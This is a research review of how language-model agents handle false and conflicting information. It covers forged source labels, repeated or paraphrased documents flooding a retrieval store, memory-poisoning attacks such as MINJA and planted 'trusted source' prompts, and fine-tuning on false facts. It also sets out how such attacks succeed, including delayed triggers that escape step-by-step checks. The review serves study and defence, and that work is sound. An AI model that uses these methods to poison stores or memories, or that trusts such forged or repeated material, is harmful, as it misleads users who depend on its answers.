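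The tentative wording of the user's assertions is unlikely to be the main reason. A person who "assumes" something sounds less certain than a document that "states" it, but the mathematics questions mostly had users who "calculated" or "determined" the answer, and the ratio for the simple assertions was nearly the same there.

The choice of models probably contributed too. In the Llama family, the average ratio was 1.19 before post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and 0.85 afterwards. The only model in both studies is Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and a rough comparison shows less conflict on it than the studies' headline results suggest. In the 2025 study, it answered wrongly 6.1% of the time when the database gave false information and 21.5% when the user did. In the 2026 study, the version without post-training also favoured users, with ratios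 of 1.28 and 1.20. The post-trained version slightly favoured users on common sense, at 1.09, and clearly favoured documents on mathematics, at 0.65.

These differences explain a good part of the disagreement, but no experiment has varied them one at a time with the same models. Schuster and colleagues also tested the labels "User" and "AI Assistant" in their set-up. Smaller models tended to choose the assistant's table and larger ones the user's, while the Gemma models always chose the user's. Neither label referred to a database, so the comparison is different, but it adds to the evidence that models follow no general rule in ranking users above or below documents.

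This question matters less for most files in a shared store, because the laboratory's report and the false certificates all reach the model as documents, so any general preference for documents helps both sides equally. It matters more when a site manager attaches a supplier's certificate to her conversation and asks the agent to read it. If the store contradicts the certificate, the situation resembles the 2025 experiment, and the agent may give the attachment extra weight because of where it appears and how she asked.

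Agents often receive retrieved passages as a tool result, a message containing the output of a program that the model has called. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested whether this format makes a model more likely to accept a claim. The study used Claude Opus 5, a much newer model than those in the other studies, and asked it to report the colour code of an invented item or abstain. In the experiment that compared the two formats directly, the model adopted a false code in 57 of 60 trials when the code appeared in a tool result and in all 60 when it appeared as ordinary text in the user's message, so the tool result had no measurable advantage. The model had no contradicting record to consult, so the experiment shows how readily it accepted a lone claim, not how it would choose between two conflicting ones.

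### Accepting false claims from either source

Users and documents both influenced the models, and the difference between them was small by comparison. Li, Li and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly by itself and gave it one false assertion. On average, the models kept their correct answer only 31% to 41% of the time, depending on the source and the set of questions. When they had been wrong and the assertion was right, they accepted it 78% to 90% of the time. Most models therefore followed outside claims without distinguishing well between true and false ones.

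Instructions changed this somewhat. One Qwen3 model was less likely to resist false assertions when told to rely only on documents or only on the user. When told to use only its own knowledge, it kept 57% of its correct answers, up from 45%. That last instruction helps little with the sealant question, because the model's own knowledge probably doesn't include the answer.

Training on a mixture of correct, false and conflicting assertions had a larger effect. The accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters rose from 10.7% to 51.7% on questions accompanied only by false assertions. But on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, the model accepted correct assertions only 65% of the time, down from 92%. A firm that uses retrieval because its model lacks the facts would lose some correct answers as a result.

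### Why a claimed source gives no protection

Source weighting would still be useful if the stated sources were accurate. Schuster and colleagues wrote the source line above every table in their experiment, and no one else could change it. In a document store, the contributor usually writes that line, and metadata copied from the file is no more reliable.

A simple application of Bayes' rule shows what is lost. Suppose a file names a recognised laboratory as its author. The odds that the file is genuine become

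odds after seeing the name = odds before × P(name | genuine) / P(name | false),

where the two probabilities are the shares of genuine and false files that name such a laboratory. If 90% of genuine files do so but only 9% of false ones, the name multiplies the odds by ten. If anyone can type the name, a contributor can put it on 90% of the false files as well. The fraction is then 1, and the name provides no information. It can even fall below 1, because a contributor can put an impressive name on every false file, while a genuine memo from the safety office may have only an employee's initials at the bottom.

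When contributors can lie about a document's source, a model that gives extra weight to the source's name does worse than one that ignores it, because that weight helps whoever lies. The contributor doesn't need to impersonate a real institution, since the agencies and newspapers in Schuster and colleagues' experiment were all fictional and the models still preferred them. A contributor could also invent circulation figures or follower counts, since the models responded to numbers that the researchers had simply written beside the names.

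In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) told models whether a human or a language model had written each document and asked for answers with citations. The models were more likely to cite documents labelled as human work, even when a language model had written them. This shows that a false source label can change which documents an answer cites, but the study did not measure whether the models adopted false claims.

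A model could disregard a false label if it could tell from the content that the passage was forged. Li, Guo and colleagues asked five of their models which of two conflicting passages was more credible, and told them which came from the user and which from the database. The models chose correctly 49% to 59% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Given only the correct passage, they correctly answered the question the passages addressed 88% to 94% of the time. They had trouble telling which passage to believe, though newer models may do better.

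Knowing more about real institutions wouldn't close this gap. *AuthorityBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the authority of websites and named entities, but a model can correctly judge that a laboratory is reliable without knowing whether the laboratory wrote the file.

Honest labels also have limits. In one of Bronder's experiments, added fields marked the record as unchecked. When the record was false, the model adopted its code in 15 of 24 trials with the fields and 14 of 24 without them. The fields made the model abstain more often only when the record was correct, and there it gave the right code in 3 of 12 trials, down from 11 of 12. The numbers are small and the fields changed several things at once, but the warning seems to have made the model less willing to answer without helping it tell true records from false ones.

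The results were very different in a separate run where the model could look up the code in a reliable source. It used the lookup tool in all 144 trials and gave the correct code every time, including the 96 trials with a false record. The tool's answer came from outside the text that contained the false claim. For the sealant, the equivalent would be querying the laboratory's own register of test results, which a contributor to the firm's store can't edit.

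## What repetition and volume do to the answer

Suppose the agent has five passages in its context and all five list the sealant as approved. Its confidence should depend on how the passages came to agree. If five laboratories each ran their own test, the agreement is strong evidence, but if one person wrote all five files, the last four add nothing to the first. Independent support means agreement between sources that did not copy one another or share an origin. Probability theory shows how much this support should raise the agent's confidence, and experiments show that language models often weight it differently.

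### How much agreement should count

Take a yes-or-no claim that has a 5% chance of being true before any report arrives, and sources that are right 80% of the time. Bayes' rule, which the last section applied to a document's stated source, gives the new odds (the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false):

odds after = odds before × P(reports | claim true) / P(reports | claim false).

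The starting odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19. A source reports the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so one report multiplies the odds by 4. That gives odds of 4/19, which is a belief of about 17%. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 4 five times:

(1/19) × 4⁵ = 1,024/19 ≈ 54,

which is a belief of about 98%. If the last four reports are copies of the first, they would read the same whether the claim was true or false. Each of them multiplies the odds by 1, and belief stays at 17%.

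Many real documents are partly copied. A supplier's data sheet may take most of its figures from an older sheet and check a few of them. Suppose each later report copies the first with probability c and is otherwise independent. If the first report supports the claim, each later report that agrees with it multiplies the odds by

(c + 0.8(1 − c)) / (c + 0.2(1 − c)).

With c = 0.9 this is 0.98 / 0.92, or about 1.07, and four such reports raise belief only from 17% to 21%.

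| Chance that a later report copies the first | Factor for each later report | Belief after five reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 98% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 52% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 21% |
| 100% | 1 | 17% |

Often a reader can't tell whether documents share an origin. Suppose it is equally likely that all five reports are independent and that all five are copies of one. The factor for the whole set is then

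(½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.8⁵) / (½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2⁵) ≈ 5.6,

and belief reaches only 23%. With eighteen agreeing reports it is about 18%, lower than with five. Eighteen independent sources of this quality would all give the right answer only about 2% of the time, so unanimous agreement on that scale suggests copying.

The same arithmetic applies when documents disagree. The firm's store has two genuine refusals and eighteen approvals. If the agent read all twenty files and counted the approvals as one report, its belief that the sealant is approved would fall to about 1%. If it counted every file as independent, the odds in favour of approval would exceed 200 million to one. The results differ only because of how many independent sources the agent assumes the files have.

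Even the first false file should multiply the odds by less than 4, because the 80% figure assumes a source that is trying to be right. Someone determined to get the sealant accepted would write the certificate whether or not an approval existed, so the certificate should multiply the odds by 1, leaving them unchanged.

### Paraphrases against separate documents

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested whether models treat rewordings of one document differently from separate documents. The test uses GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects (such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory) and 15,058 documents from Google searches. Each question has about nine documents, split almost evenly between yes and no, and the model reads the most relevant paragraph of each.

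The models first answered without any documents. Naphade then gave them up to ten documents that all opposed their answer, and recorded whether the answer flipped. In one condition the documents were distinct, and in the other a language model had paraphrased them all from a single document. The table shows the results, averaged over 200 randomly chosen questions. The last two columns give the average number of documents needed to flip an answer.

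| Model | Answers flipped, distinct documents | Answers flipped, paraphrases | Documents per flip, distinct | Documents per flip, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases of one source flipped more answers than distinct documents did in all four models, by 6 to 12 percentage points. A reader who recognised that the paraphrases shared a source would give them less weight than the distinct documents.

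However, the paraphrases needed more documents to take effect. On Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents flipped more answers when the context held only one or two documents, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. The averages in the last two columns count only the answers that flipped, so they rise when more answers flip only after many documents.

The number of available documents may explain part of this pattern. GroupQA averages between four and five documents on each side of a question, while a language model can reword one document as often as needed. If the paraphrase series ran longer for many questions, it had more chances to flip an answer, and the extra flips would have come late. Naphade's description of the test doesn't mention matching the two series for length.

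The advantage of paraphrases also shrank when the models started with one document on each side. Answers then flipped much less often, and it took more documents to flip them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the effect of adding paraphrases weakened faster than the effect of adding distinct documents. The smaller models did not show this consistently, and paraphrases were still stronger for them in some conditions.

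Naphade left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models could use only the wording to judge whether documents shared an origin. They didn't discount the paraphrases on that basis, but the experiment doesn't test what they would do with reliable source labels. (In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, naming a different account for the second copy of a table made little difference.) The questions are also disputed, so a flipped answer isn't necessarily wrong.

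The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Naphade reports that step-by-step reasoning shifted the probability of a yes answer by less than one percentage point. But the prompt asked for reasoning after the model had given an initial answer, so this is a weak test of how a model would answer if it compared the documents first.

Naphade likens the result to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as more truthful when they have met it before, which Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino reported in 1977. People in such experiments retain some trace of an earlier encounter, while a model receives every copy at once and could in principle compare them. Naphade measured only the models' answers, not the mechanisms behind them, so the comparison is limited to outward behaviour. Other experiments show that repetition doesn't always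 have this effect on models.

### Repetition when no document disagrees

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, found that repetition made almost no difference when every document supported the same answer. They asked four models 1,900 questions about invented events, so prior knowledge couldn't help. Without documents, the models answered 2% to 4% correctly.

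The researchers then supplied up to five documents, each enough on its own for GPT-4o to answer the question. The documents were exact copies, paraphrases, or separate texts in different genres (news, blogs, social media, company documents and encyclopedia articles). The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
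| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% |

The events never happened, so a model encounters these facts as it would a false claim that nothing contradicts. Given a single document, the models gave its answer more than half of the time, and four more copies made no useful difference.

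Separate documents raised the share of correct answers by 11 to 24 points, but this doesn't show that the models gave an answer more weight because independent documents supported it. The task was to find the answer in the documents, and nothing suggested the answer was false. Different documents probably helped because some were easier to read answers from. Given a single document, the models were right 80% of the time with an encyclopedia article and 53% with a social media text, so a set of five genres usually included an easier document. Exact wording doesn't fully explain the gain, because Llama 3.1 8B still improved from 42% with one document to 65% with five genres on 252 questions for which no document contained the answer's wording.

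With only one document, each model scored 2 to 6 points lower on a paraphrase than on the original. If paraphrasing also weakened the GroupQA documents, that would help explain why distinct documents flipped more answers at the start, before anything had been repeated.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested repetition on questions for which the models did have their own answer. They used the same standard as the odds calculation above, in which independent reports add up and an exact repeat counts for nothing. They gave nine open-weight models arithmetic problems with a message from a calculator or similar tool that reported a wrong result, then repeated that message up to eight times. They measured the change in the log odds of the wrong result against the right one.

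One message raised this figure by 14.6 to 42.7 on average, depending on the model. Eight identical messages raised it by 12.0 to 46.3, and in four of the nine models they had a slightly smaller effect than one message did. The models therefore came close to the ideal on exact repeats.

They were much further from it on the first message. A rise of 14.6 multiplies the odds by about two million. A source that is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are spread evenly over a thousand other numbers, justifies multiplying them by 4,000. When a single report has this much influence, repeating it can add little.

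Two different messages that agreed, such as a tool's output and a user's statement, had more effect together than one alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects. If each message alone raised the log-odds by 10, the fitted results imply that the two together would raise them by roughly 13 to 16, whereas independent evidence would raise them by 20.

These results seem to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' experiment, in which showing a model the same table twice moved its preference by 30 percentage points, but the difference in scale may explain this. A change from 35% to 65% multiplies the odds by about 3.4, which raises the log-odds by 1.2. Going from one message to eight changed Kawada and Kellis's figures by between −3.9 and +6.0, so an effect of 1.2 would hardly be noticeable there. The same effect matters a great deal when two conflicting documents have left the model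 near 50%. Repetition may therefore be a weak influence that decides close cases, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### When accurate and false passages appear together

A flooded store will often give the model both accurate and false passages. Yigit-Sert (2026) varied the proportion of false passages in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, using 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question came with three passages. The accurate ones were from Wikipedia, and a language model wrote the false ones. Yigit-Sert prompted the models to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted.

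The table covers only questions a model answered correctly on its own, and shows how often the model then answered wrongly after reading the passages.

| Passages in the context | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three accurate | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two accurate, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One accurate, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

The high error rates in the first row make the other rows hard to interpret. Yigit-Sert suggests that errors were high because the automatic search returned some noisy or incomplete passages. The effect of the false passages is the increase over the first row. For GPT-4o, that increase is 4 points with one false passage and 19 with three.

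These percentages also come from few questions. GPT-4o had 74 in this comparison. Replacing the first two accurate passages raised its errors from 28 to 31 and then 34, and replacing the last one raised them to 42. The larger final increase would fit the idea that one remaining accurate passage gives some protection, but Llama 3.1 8B, with about fifty questions, made one fewer error after its last accurate passage was replaced.

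One false passage had a far smaller effect here than in the single-document attacks by Zhang and colleagues. The comparison is loose, but part of the reason may be that the models could already answer all the TruthfulQA questions in the table correctly. The false passages also only stated a wrong answer, whereas CorruptRAG's passages included a reason to disregard the accurate ones.

False passages also made the models word their mistakes more assertively. Yigit-Sert rated each wrong answer 0 if it was hedged, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it was assertive. With three false passages, the average rating for both models was about 1.6 higher than with accurate ones, so the mistakes went from mostly hedged to mostly assertive. If this carries over to the sealant, the site manager couldn't tell from the agent's tone that anything was wrong.

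*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tests whether the balance of arguments in a model's context changes the side it takes on matters of opinion. It uses 107 debates from an Encyclopaedia Britannica website, with about a thousand arguments written by people. Models said which side they took after seeing no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. Five models answered on all the issues, and four more answered on ten issues where the first five disagreed most. Each model answered 90 times per arrangement, across six neutral wordings of the question.

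The models generally moved toward the side with more arguments, and moved further when that side's share was larger. Without any arguments to read, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It opposed removal in 97% of answers when it read only arguments against, and in 59% when it read three against and one in favour.

Sometimes a single contrary argument outweighed the rest. Llama 3.1 405B always gave a negative view of the Affordable Care Act, an American health insurance law, when the context contained only arguments against it. When the context included one argument in favour, the share of negative answers fell to 6.7%. For eight of the nine models, a single contrary argument shifted answers by more than 50 points on at least one issue.

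These models were not just counting documents. A refusal from the laboratory could therefore outweigh several false approvals if the agent finds it persuasive enough. But the experiment's questions were matters of opinion, with no correct answer, and all the arguments were genuine, so it doesn't show how often an accurate document would outweigh a group of false ones.

### Errors the model already finds plausible

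Prior knowledge can also favour a false claim. Kawada and Kellis asked nine models each arithmetic problem 48 times without help and recorded each model's most common wrong answer. They later presented that answer as a report from a tool or a user, and compared it with other wrong answers about as far from the truth.

The models adopted their own most common error in 65% to 99% of trials, and every model adopted it more often than the comparison answers. Gemma 4 31B had the largest gap, accepting 65% of reports that matched its usual mistake and only 6% of the others. The two largest Llama models accepted 99% and about 65%. On most of the problems in this comparison, the model already gave its usual mistake a higher probability than the right answer, so the report repeated an error the model was likely to make anyway.

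A false document should therefore need less support when it matches a common misconception or a reasonable guess. This is an inference from arithmetic, but it fits the sealant case well. A model that has no information about this product may still rate approval for drinking water as likely because the sealant is sold for pipework, and a false certificate would match that guess.

Correct prior knowledge only partly protects a model from wrong answers. In one group of problems that a model always solved unaided, a single report of a nearly correct answer cut its accuracy to 41%. On problems the model almost never solved, the same kind of report raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps because a nearly correct answer still gives the model some guidance.

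Larger models are somewhat harder to sway with documents. Naphade compared ten Llama and Qwen models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and measured how far documents shifted the probability of a yes answer. The fitted shift falls from 18 percentage points for the smallest size to 12 for the largest. But size explained less than half of the variation between models, and Llama 3.1 70B still flipped most of its answers when every document opposed them.

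### When volume matters and when one document is enough

Flooding can change an answer by filling the context with false passages, which leaves no room for any that contradict them, or by repeating a claim alongside passages that contradict it. Either can happen in the sealant case. If the model reads five of the twenty equally matched passages, there is a 55% chance that all five are false, a 39% chance that four are false and one is true, and a 5% chance that three are false and two are true.

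If all five passages are false, the model has nothing in its context to compare them with. Ross and colleagues' results, and Kawada and Kellis's, suggest that a single approval would then mislead the agent almost as often as five. The extra false files have their effect at retrieval, by keeping the two refusals out of the model's context. If the store holds no accurate document on the subject, the extra files are unnecessary, and one false file may be enough to mislead the agent.

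Repetition can matter more when the context contains four approvals and one refusal. By the earlier odds calculation, an ideal reader would put the chance of approval at 77% if it took the four approvals to be independent, but at 5%, the same as before reading anything, if it knew they shared an author. The experiments suggest that models tend to treat repeated claims as independent, at least when the documents leave them undecided. Schuster and colleagues found that one extra copy was enough to reverse a preference for an official source, and when Chen and colleagues added more false documents to a fixed set of correct ones, the attack succeeded more often. GroupQA suggests that repetition has a weaker effect when the documents include both sides, and the MILLSTONE results show that one persuasive passage can overturn a majority. None of these experiments tested four versions of a false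 approval against one refusal, so the outcome here is a guess.

When a model has strong, correct prior knowledge of a fact, that knowledge acts like an extra document contradicting the false ones, and the GroupQA results suggest that more false documents can overcome it. Models usually have no prior knowledge of a firm's private facts, so volume matters less there because nothing they already know contradicts the first false document.

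A larger context makes crowding less likely but leaves more room for repetition. A context of one or two passages gives a claim little chance to recur, but it can easily leave out the only accurate document. A context of twenty passages would include both refusals, along with all eighteen approvals. Most of these experiments used ten documents or fewer, so they don't show whether the effect of repetition would keep growing up to eighteen or level off well before that. Agents that run several searches and compare the results may respond differently.

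No study has varied contradiction, prior knowledge and context size together on the same models, and most of the models tested are at least a year old. A firm could run a small version of this experiment on its own agent, using a test store that nobody relies on. It would ask the agent about a product whose status the firm knows, with the genuine refusal present or absent and with one, four or eighteen invented approvals. If the answers change mainly when the firm removes the refusal, crowding is the greater danger. If they change as the firm adds approvals alongside the refusal, the agent is treating repetition as evidence.

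## How a false claim passes into memory and model weights

A false claim can outlast the files that introduced it, either as a note in the agent's memory or, after further training, in the model's weights. Either way, the claim may no longer be traceable to those files.

### From eighteen files to one note

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of attacks on agent memory, describes memory as two operations. After session t, the agent updates what it has stored:

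M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t).

M is the state of the memory and τ_t is the record of the session, including the text the agent read. U stands for whatever the software does when it saves, such as extracting facts, linking them or merging them with older entries. Before the next session, the agent selects what to load:

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t),

where x_t is the new request and ρ is a search of the memory. The second formula contains the memory but not the earlier session records. If U dropped a detail, the agent can recover it only by going back to the files.

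In the sealant case, suppose a site manager asks her question and the agent reads nine approvals and one refusal, the average mix when it retrieves ten of the twenty passages. It answers that the sealant is approved. When the session ends, the software extracts that answer as a useful fact and saves it as a one-line note. Over the following weeks, other managers ask similar questions, each search returns a slightly different selection of the eighteen files, and the software merges each new result into the note. Eventually the agent loads the note and answers without searching the store. Real products differ in what they save and when, but this sequence can happen without any fault in the software.

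The original files still contain a good deal of evidence that they are connected. Six accounts uploaded all eighteen, the upload times may be close together, phrases may recur, and perhaps none of the files describes a test of its own. The store also contains the two refusals. A one-line note omits all of this. A longer note might add that eighteen documents list the approval, which would arguably be worse because it gives the count without the reasons to doubt it.

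This matters most when new information arrives. Suppose the agent has treated the eighteen files as independent, and an administrator then discovers that one person controls all six accounts. An agent that still has the files and the upload log could recount them as a single report. That would turn near certainty of approval into strong doubt, by the odds calculation in the previous section. An agent with only the note can't make this correction, because the note doesn't mention the accounts.

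The note can also look like additional evidence. If the agent loads it and then searches the store, the context contains several approvals and a saved conclusion that agrees with them. The conclusion came from those same files, so it shouldn't change the odds any further, but the context may not show where it came from.

Shortening can also work against a false claim. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents with different kinds of memory and found that those storing whole pieces of text were the most vulnerable, because the false content survived intact. Summarising the text into notes weakened the false content somewhat. Memories that split content into separate facts resisted best, and the paper's explanation is that splitting diluted the false updates. A long false document may lose force when a summary drops its supporting detail, such as a reason to disregard older certificates, but the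 claim that a sealant is approved is short enough to survive almost any summary.

Merging also means that a flood of false files can affect memory without leaving many copies there. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, because it needs the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simple removal of duplicates would prevent. The eighteen files only need to influence the answer that the agent saves, and that one note is then enough to keep the false claim in memory.

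The security company Forcepoint has proposed storing each memory with its origin, the type of source, a risk score and whether a user confirmed it, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. It also proposed holding any new memory that contradicts an existing one until a user confirms it. These measures would preserve some of the information that a plain note loses. In the sealant example, though, the origin field would have to list every file and account behind the note, because "document store" alone would give very little information. The contradiction check would also need an earlier note recording the refusal, and there may not be one, since the first site manager to ask may have received the false answer.

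### How often attacks on memory succeed

The best-known experiment on agent memory uses questions rather than uploaded files. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, assumed the attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask the agent questions. Their attack, MINJA, leads the agent to save a false link between two things, for example that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. When somebody later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the saved record and looks up the second patient instead. The attack depends on all users sharing one memory.

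The researchers tested agents for hospital records, online shopping and general-knowledge questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the intended record, and the agent followed such a record on 76.8% of later questions from other users. The second figure ranged from 57.0% on one hospital database to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argued that such results came from idealised conditions. They repeated the attack on a hospital-records agent, first with an empty memory and then with six genuine records already in it, two of them about the targeted patient. The table shows how often the agent used the wrong patient's data. In the last two rows the attacker also asked four questions instead of two, but that change alone made almost no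 difference.

| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

A few correct records nearly stopped the attack, but retrieving more records restored much of its effect because the false ones reached the context again.

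The criticism is only partly fair to the original work. Dong and colleagues had mixed their attack with 30 to 50 genuine questions from other users, so the memory was not empty, but none of these concerned the attack's target. When they raised the number of genuine questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital database but stayed above 80% on a second hospital database and in the shop. They suggest the rate fell on the first database because its questions are short and look alike whichever patient they concern, so unrelated records could displace the false ones.

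The two studies suggest that correct records on the same subject protect a memory much more reliably than many records on other subjects. Sunil and colleagues seem too optimistic in expecting the millions of records in a real hospital system to make the attack very difficult, since millions of unrelated passages did little to stop PoisonedRAG. The difficulty would depend on how many correct records concern the patient in question. The agent's memory probably holds nothing about the sealant before the first site manager asks, which is closer to the empty condition. Sunil and colleagues also tested only one pair of patients, and their agent chose records by counting the character edits needed to turn one question into another. That method favours records with exactly the same patient number, so an agent that searches by meaning might behave differently.

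They also tried having a language model score each candidate memory for trustworthiness before saving it. With GPT-4o mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including genuine ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it saved 82 of 151 candidates, all with perfect scores, and 54 of the 82 came from the attacker. A filter applied when the agent retrieved its memories would not have removed any of them, because it used the same scores.

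*MemPoison* reports consistently higher corruption when the false content came from a tool's output or another agent than when a user typed it. This is relevant to uploaded files because agents often receive passages retrieved from them as tool output. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories more readily, which helps agents on long tasks, also gives attackers more opportunities.

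A false memory may do nothing for a long time, which makes it hard to test for. Researchers at the Universities of Regina and Calgary examined 2,614 simulated sequences of agent steps under four kinds of attack. One of them described the work in an article for The Conversation, which Stuff, a South African technology site, republished. Attacks that shifted the agent's behaviour slowly, or that waited for a trigger, could pass checks on individual steps and become visible only in later interactions. In some cases the behaviour looked worse at one stage and better at the next before the attack took effect. The article gives no success rates, so it can't be used to estimate how often these attacks work. A firm that tested its agent the day after the sealant files arrived could get a clean result because nobody had yet asked about the sealant.

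### Planted instructions, false facts and real use

Much of this research mixes false statements with instructions. In MINJA, the attacker claims that a patient's data has moved and also tells the agent to use the other patient's number. In the simulated sequences, one of the four attacks rewrote the agent's policies, which are rules more than facts. These success rates therefore don't measure how often an agent would remember a false certificate that came without instructions.

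Other attacks plant something closer to a false fact. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies documents, web pages and code repositories that cause an assistant to store an invented memory about its user, which can go unused for a while and then resurface in several later conversations. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes two attacks: MemMorph, which disguises malicious records as technical facts to influence which tool an agent chooses, and MemCollusion, which combines fragments that look harmless individually. In Forcepoint's example, hidden text on a web page names a made-up company as the official provider for emergency travel bookings. The assistant saves this as a fact and recommends the company a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled.

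The clearest evidence of real use involves instructions planted in an assistant's memory. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, intended to do this. The companies were ordinary businesses in fields such as finance, health and law, and many had put the prompts behind buttons for summarising a page. A user who clicked one sent the assistant a request for a summary together with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Ready-made tools for this were publicly available, marketed as a way to appear more often in AI answers.

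Such an instruction changes how the assistant weighs sources without asserting anything about a product, so it could affect the assistant's response to every later claim from that company. Some of the prompts also inserted whole passages of marketing copy, including lists of product features. These passages do amount to planted claims of fact.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many changed an assistant's memory or recommendations. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations come from researchers.

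Counts of attacks also leave out accidents. An agent that reads an outdated data sheet and saves its contents forms a false memory in the same way, but nobody would report it as a security incident.

### When the files become training data

When a firm fine-tunes a model on past questions and answers, for instance to teach it the firm's style, the training data can contain more copies of a false claim than the document store did. Eighteen files may have led the agent to answer two hundred times that the sealant is approved, in slightly different words each time and with no source attached.

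*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tests how such training affects a model's decisions as well as its answers. Tian and Rizoiu continued training eight language models on text containing false statements about capital cities, with 1,000 statements for each altered fact. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on the same text with the true capitals. They then asked the models about the capitals directly and had them play a game.

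In the game, a simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight cities. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each naming four of the cities and asking whether the capital is among them. Each city a has its own pattern w(a) of seven correct answers. If b is the pattern of answers the model gave, the program picks the city that minimises

d(b, w(a)) = the number of questions on which b and w(a) differ.

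Any two cities' patterns differ on four questions, so one wrong answer can't change the pick. The program never varies, so the pick can change only if the model's answers change. The table gives average results for four of the eight models.

| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | Game picks the false capital, after true / false training | Game picks the true capital, after true / false training |
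|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 96.1% |

When asked directly, the models almost always preferred the false capital, yet the game seldom ended on it. This is partly because the game tolerates errors. The false city can win only if at least two of the four answers that separate it from the true one are wrong. But the effect was already weaker before the program combined the answers. On a single question that separated the two cities, the smallest model favoured the answer matching the false city 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% after truthful training.

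The reverse case, in which a model answers a direct question correctly but still leads to the false capital in a game, matters more to anyone checking a model for false claims. When trained on half as many false statements, two of the smaller models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so they would have answered a direct question about those facts correctly. The researchers counted the games in which a truthfully trained model led to the true capital and the falsely trained one led to the false capital. For the smallest model, 26 of 63 such games involved facts on which it still preferred the true capital, while differences between two truthfully trained copies would account for only about three. For the larger of the two models, the count was 12 of 18, against an expected 1.5.

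A direct question shows only which answer the model ranks first, so it misses this. In the smallest model, the gap between the true and false answers for the facts that passed had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 per token on a logarithmic scale. The true answer still ranked first, but its advantage had fallen from a factor of about 98 million to about 1.2.

Training on false capitals also caused mistakes that looked unrelated to it. Gemma 2's share of correct picks fell by 26.4 percentage points, but its share of picks for the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. Some of its answers fitted the true capital and some the false one, and such a mixture can point to a third city. In the sealant case, a model with the same problem might recommend a different unsuitable product, and an investigator looking for the original claim would miss the connection. A general test might not reveal the problem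 either. On a broad exam of 14,042 questions, Qwen3.5 scored 0.31 points lower after training on false capitals than after training on true ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

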